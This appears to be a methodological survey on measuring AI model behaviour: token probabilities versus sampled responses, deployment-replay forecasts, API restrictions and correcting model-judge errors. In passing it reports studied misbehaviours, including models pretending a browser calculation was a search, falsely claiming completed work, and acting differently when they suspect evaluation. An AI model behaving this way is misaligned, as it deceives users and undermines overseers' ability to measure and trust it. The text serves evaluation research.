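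Token probabilities and written responses agree most closely on ratings. Abassy and colleagues compared written and expected ratings for 582 general statements, using six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Two of these, OLMo 3 and Qwen3, date from 2025. Each model answered seven questions about each statement, such as how acceptable it was or how common the property it described was. The correlation between the two ratings ranged from 0.77 to 0.99 across models and questions.

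The conditions favoured agreement. The models had to reply with a single number, decoding was greedy, and almost all the probability was on valid ratings. The researchers also switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode, so no reasoning trace came before the number.

Even then, the written rating was not always the most probable one. Qwen3 wrote its most probable rating for 95% to 99% of the statements, but OLMo 3 did so for only 58% on a question with a 0-to-100 scale. Part of the reason is that a number can take several tokens. Suppose a model writes numbers digit by digit and gives 100 a probability of 0.30, and 80 and 85 a probability of 0.25 each. The most probable rating is 100, but the first digit is 8 with a probability of at least 0.50, so greedy decoding starts with 8 and cannot produce 100. Small differences in how the software split the two sets of prompts into tokens added to the disagreement.

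Expected and written ratings can also correlate highly and still differ. If every expected rating were one point above the written one, the correlation would be 1. The study's results are good evidence that expected ratings put statements in nearly the same order as written ones. They are weaker evidence about whether an expected rating equals the average that repeated sampling would give, because each model wrote only one rating per question.

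Abassy and colleagues also tried the direct method that Hu and Levy recommend. They measured how probable each statement was as text, for example by the average log-probability of "carry malaria" after "Mosquitoes". On a set of 84 statements that people had rated for acceptability, this measure correlated with the human ratings at 0.39 to 0.46, while the models' written ratings correlated at 0.51 to 0.84. Hu and Levy compared almost identical sentences, so word choice had little effect. The 84 statements share few words, so their probabilities probably also reflect the length and frequency of those words. Two measures based on the same model's token probabilities can therefore differ greatly in how well they track its answers.

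Another study found that the choice of method made no clear difference to accuracy. Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025), in *MORABLES*, asked models to choose the moral of a fable from five options. In a check on 100 fables, they ran two models three times at temperature 1 and scored each run twice, once by the option label the model generated and once by the label with the highest probability.

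| Model | Accuracy of generated label | Accuracy of most probable label |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70.0% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 83.0% | 81.5% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though a hundred fables are too few to rule out a gap of a few percentage points. More importantly, both methods use the same first token. The models were instructed to reply with only the label, so no later text could contradict it. The check therefore compares sampling a label with taking the most likely one, and cannot show whether first tokens predict longer responses. It also reports only accuracy, which can stay the same while many individual answers change.

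The same paper shows that a short-answer format can fail. Without the one worked example in the main prompt, the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, a large model from December 2024, fell from 70.6% to 50.4%, mainly because many responses were not in a valid format. Marcuzzo and colleagues left smaller models out of this comparison because those models did not follow the format without an example.

### Predicting what an agent does

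Agents are a much harder case because they work through a task in many steps, using tools and sometimes asking the user questions. *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave models 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip, along with web search, a tool for running code and a simulated user. A judge model read the full record of each attempt and classified the agent's behaviour in 23 respects, such as whether it asked for missing information or admitted a mistake.

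The researchers also tested whether token probabilities could predict these results for four open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and three from Google's Gemma 4 family. They asked each model how an assistant typically behaves, for example when a user's requirements conflict, without showing it any options. They then supplied a full description of each possible behaviour, such as explaining the conflict and offering an alternative, and calculated the average log-probability the model assigned to the description's tokens. They took the description with the highest average as the prediction.

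The prediction matched the agent's most common behaviour in 26 of 92 cases (28.3%), with one case for each of four models on each of 23 questions. Each question had three to five possible behaviours, and random guessing would have been right about 25% of the time, or in about 23 cases. The difference is too small to distinguish from luck. The paper also gives a chance level of 33.3%, but this applies to a separate test in which models answered a questionnaire ten times and a tie could count as a match.

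The method is a form of sequence scoring, and its results depended heavily on how it handled length. Summing the log-probabilities instead of averaging them left the top description unchanged for only 30.4% of the questions.

The 28.3% is not comparable with the agreement rates for multiple-choice questions. First-token scoring tries to predict the answer to the question in the prompt, but here the prompt asked about behaviour in general, and the researchers compared the result with what the model did on other prompts, over many steps. Written answers to such questions did not reliably predict behaviour either. When the same four models filled in the multiple-choice questionnaire, their most frequent answer matched their most common behaviour 45.7% of the time. Across all 14 models that took the questionnaire, 96.4% of answers said that the assistant openly admits its mistakes, but the judge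 found this behaviour in only 22.9% of relevant cases.

Token probabilities did worse than written self-reports at finding the most common behaviour, but much of the difficulty comes from asking a model about its behaviour instead of observing it. Song and colleagues also compared the full distributions, on a scale where 1 means identical. Token probabilities scored 0.492 and the questionnaire 0.434 for these four models. Both scores are low, since uniform random answers scored 0.581 in the test with 14 models.

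### When the two methods agree

For a multiple-choice question, the total probability of the option letters limits how far first-token scoring can be off. Call this total m, and suppose that every response that opens with a letter keeps to that choice. If an option's renormalised share is s, then s × m of all responses open with its letter. The remaining 1 − m of the responses open with something else, and anywhere from none to all of them may go on to choose the option. Its true rate therefore lies in this range:

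s × m ≤ rate ≤ s × m + (1 − m)

The share and the rate therefore differ by at most 1 − m. If the letters hold 99% of the probability, a share of 0.60 means a true rate between 0.594 and 0.604. If they hold only half, as in the multiple-choice version of the investment example, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.80. A preamble such as "Sure!" or a refusal in the model's own words takes probability away from the letters, which widens the range.

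The total probability of the answer letters does not show whether the model sticks with the letter it writes first. One response in *My Answer is C* opened with "C. A little more positively" and went on to say that D might be right too. If 5% of responses open with one letter and end with another answer, the estimated share can be off by up to another five percentage points. To find out how often this happens, the evaluator has to let the model finish some responses and read them.

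The two methods should therefore agree closely when the model gives a short answer in a fixed format, puts nearly all the probability on valid options, and writes nothing after the first token that changes the answer. The rating task of Abassy and colleagues nearly met these conditions, although answers with several digits caused some disagreement.

Meeting these conditions only ensures that the probabilities match the model's answers to that particular prompt. Users rarely list the possible answers when they ask a question. Lyu and colleagues give the example of asking which element is the second most common in the solar system. A model that has to choose from a list picks helium, which is correct, but in its free response it says oxygen and discusses the Earth's crust. Even switching from one short format to another can matter. In *MORABLES*, the best models contradicted their own choice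 of moral in roughly 20% of cases when the researchers changed how they posed the question.

Whether the model endorses the investment plan in an open-ended response may depend on a warning in the third paragraph or on the balance between praise and criticism, so there may be no single token that settles it. For an agent, the outcome also depends on search results and the user's replies, which are not yet in the text when the model computes its first token probabilities.

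## Why do evaluations of deployed models draw whole responses?

Evaluators who want to know how a deployed chat model behaves usually let it write full responses and count how many show the behavior they are studying. This suits what they want to measure, because users receive whole responses and many current models reason before they answer. Token probabilities are also harder to obtain, because the companies that run the largest models have closed off much of the access needed to get them.

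### What users receive

The argument from user experience has three premises:

1. A user who sends a prompt receives one complete response, which the deployed configuration generates at random.
2. An evaluator who sends the same prompt to the same configuration draws from the same distribution of responses.
3. The share of the evaluator's draws that show a behaviour is an unbiased estimate of its probability in that distribution.

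It follows that the share of draws showing the behaviour estimates the share of such conversations in which users encounter it.

The argument does not depend on how the system produces its text. A response may depend on a reasoning trace (text the model writes to work through a problem before answering), a web search, or a filter that replaces the text at the last moment. The count includes all of these effects, provided the judge labels the responses correctly.

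For the same reason, the single most likely response is a poor substitute. Suppose users ask whether they can stop taking a prescribed medicine, and 10% of the model's responses tell them to stop without seeing a doctor. If greedy decoding produces one of the other responses, an evaluator who relies on it will never see the bad advice, however often they repeat the test. But if a million users send that prompt, about 100,000 will get the bad advice. An evaluator who draws 30 responses at random has about a 96% chance of seeing it at least once.

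Greedy decoding can hide improvements too. If an update lowered the rate of bad advice from 10% to 0.1%, the number of users who get it would fall from about 100,000 to about 1,000, but the most likely response could be the same safe one before and after.

Token probabilities don't have this weakness, because an evaluator can read a probability of 0.10 without sampling any responses, but medical advice rarely depends on one word.

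The estimate is for one response, but users often receive several in a conversation. If each of five responses had an independent 10% chance of showing the behaviour, about 41% of users would see it at least once. Real responses are not independent, because the model's earlier answers are part of the input for the next one. An evaluator should say whether a rate is per response or per conversation.

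### Where tests differ from real use

The second premise often fails, because evaluators rarely send exactly what users send. Across all users, the rate is an average over their prompts:

overall rate = Σ D(x) × behaviour rate for x, summed over all prompts x

D(x) is the share of user requests that consist of prompt x, including any earlier conversation. Suppose 90% of users who ask about investments describe ordinary plans, and the model gives them reckless advice 1% of the time. The other 10% describe likely scams, and the model gives them reckless advice 20% of the time. The overall rate of reckless advice is then 2.9%. A test set with equal numbers of both kinds of prompt would give 10.5% for the same model, and drawing more responses to those prompts would only make that estimate more precise.

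The evaluator may also test a configuration other than the deployed one. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* reports that the model, released in September 2026, has its own system prompt on the company's website and in its apps. An evaluator who uses the API, the interface for software developers, has to supply this prompt separately. Memory is harder to reproduce. In July 2026, Anthropic changed Claude's memory to a set of entries that the model reads and updates during conversations, so two people who type the same question may in effect send different prompts.

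Filters can change which model answers. In the Claude Cowork app, when a safeguard catches a request to Claude Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and handles the rest of the chat, according to Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork*. Through the API, a blocked request to Fable 5.1 returns a refusal, and the developer has to arrange any switch to another model, according to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*. An evaluation through the API could record a refusal where an app user would get an answer.

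How often requests are blocked also changes between versions. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's figures, Fable 5.2, released in November, blocks about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. An older Opus model still answers the blocked requests.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news report on the same release, quotes Anthropic as finding that Fable 5.2 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5.2, more often express suspicion that they are being evaluated than any of the company's other recent models do. Anthropic adds that this makes it harder to judge how they will perform in the real world.

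These are serious objections to many published behaviour rates, but they aren't reasons to prefer token probabilities. Measuring token probabilities with the same unrepresentative prompt and no system prompt has the same problems, and the model may still suspect a test. One model's probabilities also can't show what a different model will write when a filter passes the request to it. The remedy is to make the prompts and the configuration more realistic.

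### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to do this by having new models respond to conversations that real users had with older ones. The work dates to a 2025 post by the company's researchers, *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment before deployment*. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) cite the post in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* as an earlier use of production data to predict undesirable behaviour.

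*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives the fullest account. The researchers picked user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, after removing identifying information. They deleted everything after each chosen message and had the new model write the next response. A judge model, GPT-5 Thinking, labelled these responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as disallowed sexual content or lying about the use of tools. The share of responses with each label was the forecast of its rate after release. Once the model was released, the researchers applied the same judge to its real conversations and compared the rates.

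They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, involving four models in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the production rates, although they had updated their software after the model's release. For three earlier releases, they made the comparison retrospectively.

The typical forecast was fairly close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000 responses, an error of that size would mean a forecast of either 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000.

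For GPT-5.4, the researchers also compared the forecasts with two simpler predictions. One was that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The other was an extrapolation from "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that OpenAI chose because they had caused misbehaviour before. It covered only the nine kinds of disallowed content. The table shows how often the replayed conversations gave the smaller error.

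| Change in the true rate | Closer than assuming no change | Closer than Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.5 or more | 8 of 11 categories | 4 of 4 |
| By less than that | 3 of 9 categories | 2 of 5 |

The first comparison is less impressive than it looks, because assuming no change is necessarily less accurate the more a category changes, and nobody knows before the release which categories will change. On the test the researchers had specified in advance, the forecasts were not better overall than assuming no change. They did beat the Challenging Prompts, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). Since those prompts also came from real users, this is modest evidence that a representative sample predicts rates better than a collection of difficult cases.

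The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases in 100,000 responses, while the production rate was 35.2.

To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 respond again to its own production conversations. The model and prompts now matched production, so any difference beyond sampling noise had to come from how they ran the test. This difference accounted for most of the error in the worst categories. Without it, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that generated responses differently from the production service, and they have since fixed it. Even with the right model and real prompts, a developer can badly misestimate a rate if the rest of the configuration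 is wrong.

The true rate of a behaviour also changes over time. Misbehaviour rates often varied more during a single model's deployment than between successive models, although the largest changes occurred between models. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of this variation. A behaviour rate therefore applies to a particular period as well as a particular model, and the researchers suggest using the most recent conversations available.

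When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for six groups of conventional evaluations. Many of the conventional evaluations were easy to spot because they contained exam questions or asked for a solution in a file with a telltale name. The comparison shows that replaying conversations removes such clues, but it does not measure how much a model's behaviour changes when it notices them.

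The method has limits even for OpenAI. The sample left out business customers, API users, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The new model wrote only one response per conversation, so the test could not show how users would react or how the conversation would continue. OpenAI also warns that its experiments could not measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, so those need different methods.

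Agents are harder to replay, because web pages and files may have changed since the original conversation, and giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage the evaluation is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues addressed this by having a second language model write the tools' responses. They tested this method on about 120,000 coding sessions of OpenAI employees, showing a judge model a real and a simulated session side by side and asking it to pick the real one. At first, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

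That result concerns how convincing the sessions looked, but matching behaviour rates is a more relevant check. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 repeated its own coding sessions in this way, the misbehaviour rates were just about within the error bars of the real rates.

Outside evaluators have no access to production conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share. Five OpenAI models wrote new final responses to about 100,000 of these conversations. The predicted rate was within a factor of about 11 of the production rate 95% of the time. That is accurate enough to distinguish a behaviour that occurs once in a hundred responses from one that occurs once in a hundred thousand, but not to show whether a new model has halved a rate.

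For six kinds of misbehaviour related to agents and tools, such as claiming to have completed work, the prediction errors were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, and in about two thirds of the sample the user wrote no more than two messages. Sheahan and Carroll also generated the responses with OpenAI's production safety systems, so an outsider using an API may get less accurate results.

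### Answers that come after reasoning

Reasoning creates a different problem for token probabilities, and realistic prompts don't solve it. A model that reasons first writes a trace and then an answer that depends on it. The probability of answer A to prompt x is an average over every trace the model might write:

P(A | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(A | x, r), summed over all reasoning traces r

P(r | x) is the probability of trace r, and P(A | x, r) is the probability of the answer given that trace. Suppose the model has to say whether the bad investment plan is sound, and A is "yes". In 60% of cases, the trace concludes that the plan is sound, and "yes" then has a probability of 0.99. In the other 40%, the trace finds the flaw, and "yes" has a probability of 0.01. The true probability of "yes" is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598.

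An evaluator who reads the probability of "yes" after one reasoning trace will see either 0.99 or 0.01. Each is exact for that trace, but neither is close to the overall probability of 0.598. Reading the probabilities for the model's first token doesn't help either, because that token belongs to the trace and may be a word like "The" or "Let". If the evaluator switches reasoning off, the probability of "yes" describes a configuration that the reasoning model's users never encounter.

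The evaluator can draw many traces, read the probability of "yes" after each, and average the readings. This gives an unbiased estimate, but it saves little work, because most of the cost lies in generating the traces. It may not add much precision either. The variance of a single counted answer has two parts:

variance of a counted answer = variance of P(A | x, r) between traces + average of P(A | x, r) × (1 − P(A | x, r))

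The first part of the variance comes from the random choice of trace, and the second from the random choice of answer after the trace. Reading the probability removes only the second part. In the example, the two parts are about 0.2305 and 0.0099, so a hundred probability readings are as precise as about 104 counted answers.

Averaging token probabilities can be much more precise than counting answers when the reasoning leaves the answer open. If half the traces gave "yes" a probability of 0.65 and the other half gave it 0.55, the variance between traces would be only 0.0025, compared with 0.24 for a counted answer. Averaging the probabilities from 100 traces would then be as precise as counting 9,600 answers. This is worth the effort in such cases, provided that the answer is a single token and the rest of the response does not contradict it.

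The argument applies to a large share of current models. According to Anthropic's comparison of its models, reasoning is always on for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 also have an "adaptive" reasoning mode. In this mode, the model decides when to reason and for how long. Some responses may therefore have a long trace and others none, and the sum has to cover both cases.

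For agents, the average has to include the results of searches and programs as well as the traces. The model's token probabilities can't provide the probability that a website is down or that a user changes their mind.

### What the companies' interfaces allow

Even where token probabilities would be useful, evaluators often can't get them. In May 2026, Microsoft's page on the OpenAI reasoning models it offers through Azure listed temperature, top-p and both settings for requesting log-probabilities as unsupported. The page covers models up to GPT-5.5. Some of these models let developers turn reasoning off, but the list makes no exception for that case. The earlier coin-flip study could get the 20 most likely tokens from OpenAI because it used GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering.

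Anthropic has tightened its limits on sampling settings since 2025, when developers could still set either temperature or top-p. According to Anthropic's migration guide for Claude Opus 5, any non-default value for temperature, top-p or top-k (which limits sampling to the k most likely tokens) returns an error. The same restrictions apply to Claude Fable 5, according to Anthropic's guide for moving to it from Opus 5.

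Intermediaries can hide these limits. OpenRouter ignores the sampling settings for Claude 5 Sonnet instead of returning an error, so an evaluator who requests a temperature of zero would receive randomly sampled responses and might publish them as the results of greedy decoding.

Controlling where an answer begins has also become harder. With some models, an evaluator can prefill the response by writing its first words, such as "The correct answer is", and letting the model continue. Anthropic no longer allows prefilling for Fable 5.1, and a request to disable reasoning also returns an error. Developers can still turn reasoning off in Opus 5, but only at the lower levels of "effort", the setting that controls how much work the model puts into a response.

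The reasoning text is mostly hidden. For Opus 5, Anthropic returns an empty field in place of the trace by default, and a summary if the developer asks for more. Evaluators can still count final answers, but hiding the trace can make those answers harder to judge. When Williams and colleagues hid the traces from their judge in a test with WildChat, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the increase was not statistically significant.

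Evaluators can still get a useful behaviour rate without control over the sampling settings. Developers who build on the model now have to use the default settings, so responses sampled at those settings show how the model behaves in their products. The restrictions mainly hurt researchers who want to vary the temperature or examine the token probabilities.

### Estimating hidden token probabilities from draws

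Evaluators can recover some of the hidden information about token probabilities from sampled responses. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) developed tests for whether one language model (the suspect) derives from another. One test uses the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to the original model's training texts. They note that when the suspect model returns only tokens, a tester can first estimate the probabilities from those tokens.

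The simplest way to estimate a token's probability from responses is to send the same prompt many times and count how often the token appears at the position of interest. If "Yes" comes first in 120 of 400 responses, its estimated probability is 0.30, with a standard error of about 0.023. Rare tokens require many more responses to measure precisely. A token with a probability of 0.001 would appear about ten times in 10,000 responses, and the standard error would be almost a third of the estimate.

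Estimating token probabilities at later positions takes more responses, because only those with the same preceding text count. If 5% of responses begin with "It depends on", then 10,000 draws yield about 500 observations of the next word. With prefilling, every response could start with those words, but the evaluator needs an interface that permits it.

Another shortcut uses logit bias, which adds a chosen number b to the raw score of one token. By the softmax formula, this multiplies the token's odds by eᵇ at temperature 1. With b = 6.9, a token with a probability of 0.001 would appear in about half of all draws. The evaluator could measure the new rate with a few hundred responses, convert it to odds, and divide by eᵇ to get the original odds. Microsoft also lists logit bias as unsupported for reasoning models.

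When a model reasons before answering, counting final answers directly estimates the average over traces. In the investment example, an evaluator would count about 598 "yes" answers in 1,000 responses without seeing any traces or token probabilities. The count doesn't show that each trace leads to a "yes" probability of either 0.99 or 0.01. An evaluator needs that information to study how reasoning determines the answer, but not to measure how often users get a "yes".

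### Which reasons apply to open-weight models?

Companies choose to restrict access to some models, but these restrictions do not apply to models whose weights anyone can download, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS or Google's Gemma 4. An evaluator who runs such a model can read the probability of every token, choose any temperature, insert a reasoning trace and write the start of the answer. Evaluators of open-weight models could therefore stop counting sampled responses if restricted access were the only reason to do so.

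The other two reasons still hold for open-weight chat models. Their users also receive whole responses, and an evaluator who knows every token probability still cannot add up the probabilities of all the responses the model could write. If the model reasons before it answers, the evaluator also has to draw the reasoning traces.

An open-weight model may have no single deployed configuration to test, because many companies and individuals can run it, each with their own system prompt, temperature and filters. A count made with one operator's settings estimates what that operator's users receive, and the rate may differ for other operators. If an operator discloses its setup, however, the evaluator can reproduce it exactly, which is rarely possible with a closed service.

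## How does a written response become a count?

Before an evaluator can count how often a behaviour occurs in full responses, a judge (a person, a rule or a model) must label each response. Labelling errors can distort the measured rate even if the evaluator collects many responses.

### Writing the criterion

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, trained two open-weight models on documents about fictional characters with two traits each. One character, Ducky, explains science like a rubber duck and also talks people out of human friendships. When they then trained the models only to explain science this way, the models began to discourage human friendships too.

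Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote ten test messages in which users describe trouble with a friend. The tested model answered each message ten times at a temperature of 0.5 and a top-p of 0.8, each time with a different random seed (the number that starts the software's random choices). Gemini 3.1 Pro then read each of the 100 responses together with the user's message and a written criterion, and labelled it YES, NO or REFUSAL. The behaviour rate is the share of YES labels among all 100 responses.

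A response meets the criterion only if it explicitly encourages the user to give up a human friendship in favour of a relationship with the assistant. Advice to drop an unkind friend and spend more time with a sister is therefore a NO, and so is a response that only weakly implies the behaviour. A looser criterion, such as "speaks badly of the friend", could give a much higher rate for the same responses, so a published rate needs the criterion's exact wording beside it.

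For the investment plan, the evaluator has to decide whether "It could work if you can afford to lose the money" is an endorsement. The evaluator should use a few trial responses to fix the criterion for such cases before labelling the rest. Otherwise they may start to favour the reading that gives the expected result.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Scherrer and colleagues gave 28 models 1,367 scenarios, each with two possible actions, and counted answers that chose the same action in different words as one choice. In one scenario, a basketball player can fake a foul to win a free throw, and at least seven of the models strongly preferred to fake it.

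The researchers asked about each scenario in three ways. The model had to pick A or B, repeat the preferred action word for word, or answer yes or no when asked whether it preferred one action over the other. "A", "yes" and a whole sentence could therefore all mean playing fairly. The researchers also swapped the order of the actions, so "yes" meant playing fairly in one version and faking the foul in the other.

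Scherrer and colleagues used a set of rules to match each response to an action. The rules checked first for an exact match with the expected answer, then for common variations, and finally for matching word stems. To estimate the probability of each action, the researchers drew ten responses per wording for ambiguous scenarios and five for clear ones, then averaged the action's share of responses over the six wordings.

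They left invalid answers out of the calculation, whereas Hahm and colleagues kept refusals in the denominator. Suppose that 30 of 100 responses endorse the investment plan, 50 advise against it and 20 decline to answer. Users receive an endorsement in 30% of all responses, but the model endorses the plan in 37.5% of the responses that take a position. If the evaluator also reports the refusal rate, readers can convert one figure into the other.

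When a wording produced no valid answer, Scherrer and colleagues entered a probability of 0.5. This makes a model that never answered look like one evenly split between the actions, so a missing value would be safer. They also instructed models not to open with phrases such as "I cannot". Their results therefore show which action a model picks when pressed to choose, and users who ask without that instruction may get more refusals.

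Other responses are hard to label because they partly comply, or praise a plan and warn against it in equal measure. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports a human audit in which many responses remained ambiguous even after two raters had settled their disagreements, although the audit deliberately included extra cases on which automatic judges differed. An evaluator can label such responses separately and calculate the rate twice, first counting all of them as showing the behaviour and then none. If the two rates are far apart, the criterion probably needs more work.

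### Rules, people and models

Rules are quick to apply and give the same response the same label every time, but they often mislabel free text. A rule that searches for "recommend" would count "I can't recommend this plan" as an endorsement. People can read such sentences correctly, but they are slow and don't always agree. When Scherrer and colleagues had three annotators mark which moral rules an action broke, all three agreed about 83% of the time for clear scenarios and 70% for ambiguous ones.

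*My Answer is C* shows how much the method of matching a written answer to an option can matter. The researchers labelled 2,070 written answers to opinion questions by hand, set aside a fifth for testing, and compared five methods.

| Method | Labels that were correct |
|---|---|
| String matching (a rule that searches for set text) | 55% |
| Mistral 7B, with no examples | 35% |
| Mistral 7B, with four examples in the prompt | 72% |
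| Mistral 7B, trained on 80 labelled answers | 96% |
| Mistral 7B, trained on 1,000 labelled answers | 99% |

The same small model did worse than string matching when given no examples, but was almost perfect after training. If 45% of the labels had been wrong, the study could hardly have measured how often first tokens and written answers disagree. The 99% figure applies to answers from the same models to the same questions, so a new survey would need another check.

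Many evaluators now use a large general-purpose model with written instructions as the judge, instead of training a small one. The form of the judge's answer can affect its accuracy. In *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2023) had ChatGPT rate the coherence of news summaries. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.34 when it could give only a number, and at 0.64 when it analysed the summary first. Newer models may need the analysis step less, but it also gives the evaluator an explanation to check.

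### How accurate are model judges?

To check how often a model judge is right, the evaluator needs a sample of responses that people have labelled without seeing the judge's labels. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models refuse, used 100 responses. Two authors labelled them independently and then resolved their disagreements. The model judge gave the right label for 95 of them. But 77 of the 100 responses were refusals of some kind, so a judge that called everything a refusal would have been right 77% of the time. The study therefore also reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.857, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

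Larger checks gave slightly lower figures. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models go along with research misconduct, two model judges each rated nearly a thousand responses and agreed with the consensus of three people on 90.8% and 91.5% of them.

A judge's accuracy can fall as the labels become finer. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tests whether models invent software components that don't exist. Its judge agreed with human labels on the outcome for 94% of 138 responses. Among the 42 responses that both the judge and the humans called hallucinations, they agreed on the type of behaviour only 67% of the time. The 94% may be too high, because the researchers re-examined every label on which they disagreed with the judge but none on which they agreed, which could raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

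A single accuracy figure also hides the direction of the errors. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of safety in models that process speech, compares a judge with human labels on 500 responses:

| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Human: safe | 271 | 43 |
| Human: unsafe | 3 | 183 |

The judge labelled 90.8% of the responses correctly, and 43 of its 46 mistakes were false alarms. It found 183 of the 186 unsafe responses, a sensitivity of 98.4%, but its specificity, the share of safe responses it labelled correctly, was only 86.3%. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which covers human rights, the judges Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, while ChatGPT did the opposite.

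A judge that is accurate on ordinary text can be inaccurate on other kinds. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that safety judges did little better than chance on the distorted text that attacks on a model can produce.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If the evaluator knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, they can correct the rate. The judge flags some responses correctly and others by mistake, so *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from this relationship:

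observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 3.8% of responses. The true rate is then 0.018 / 0.88, or about 2.0%. At a true rate of 2%, 200 of 10,000 responses show the behaviour. The judge flags 180 of them and 2% of the other 9,800, which is 196 responses, so more than half of the 376 flagged responses are false alarms.

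Drawing more responses does not remove this error. With a million responses, the observed rate would be very close to 3.8%, but the true rate would still be 2.0%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Confidence intervals calculated from the judge's uncorrected labels almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the two kinds of error cancelled.

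Their analysis also shows that the observed rate is too high when the true rate is below (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), and too low when the true rate is above it. This threshold is about 17% for the judge in our example, so that judge would understate the endorsement rate for the investment plan, reporting about 35% instead of 38%. *SARSteer* calls its judge's rates upper bounds on the true ones, which is correct by this formula as long as the true rate is below about 89%.

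Judge errors also shrink the measured differences between models. If an update halves the true rate from 2% to 1%, the observed rate falls by less than a quarter, from 3.76% to 2.88%.

The correction depends on accurate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. If the specificity in the example were 0.97 instead of 0.98, the true rate would be 0.9%, and if it were 0.99, the true rate would be 3.1%. Estimating specificity from two hundred hand-labelled responses without the behaviour would leave a standard error of about 0.01, which is too large to distinguish between these values. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

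Sensitivity is hard to estimate for rare behaviours. At a rate of 2%, a random sample of 200 responses contains only about four that show the behaviour. The evaluator can label extra examples from prompts that produce it more often. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid when the hand-labelled set has a different share of positive examples from the set being measured, provided the judge makes each kind of mistake at the same rate in both. That condition may fail if the extra examples are easier to recognise or come from another model. The evaluator also can't rely only on responses that the judge has flagged, because these leave out every case it missed.

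An evaluator with human labels could also skip the judge and calculate the rate from those labels alone. Lee and colleagues compared this approach with using the labels to correct the judge's count, assuming the same number of human labels and an unlimited supply of judged responses. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two responses, the human labels alone gave a more precise estimate for all seven judges tested. On an easier benchmark, the corrected judge did better. By their formula, if the true rate were 38%, correcting a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 would be as precise as using about four times as many human labels alone. At a true rate of 2%, the human labels alone would be more precise than the corrected judge.

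Hahm and colleagues checked their judge differently. They had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 relabel all 4,800 responses from the main experiment. The original judge put the rate of the behaviour that the final training had not targeted at 23% to 93%, depending on the model and character, and each new judge put it at 25% to 93%. None of the three judges found this behaviour in the comparison models that had gone through only one of the two training stages. The main result is therefore unlikely to come from errors specific to one judge, but human labels would be needed to find mistakes that all three share.

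### What to report from repeated draws

Once every response has a label, the evaluator can summarise K independent draws for a prompt in several ways. For the investment plan, with p = 0.38 and K = 5, the values are:

| Quantity | Formula | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rate | p | 0.38 | How often does a single response endorse the plan? |
| At least once | 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ | 0.91 | How likely is at least one endorsement in five attempts? |
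| Every time | pᴷ | 0.008 | How likely are all five responses to endorse it? |

The at-least-once rate suits cases where even a single occurrence is harmful, for example when someone can keep asking until the model gives dangerous instructions. The every-time rate is most useful for behaviour the developer wants. If a model warns about a dangerous drug combination in 95% of responses, the chance that five users in a row all get the warning is only 77%.

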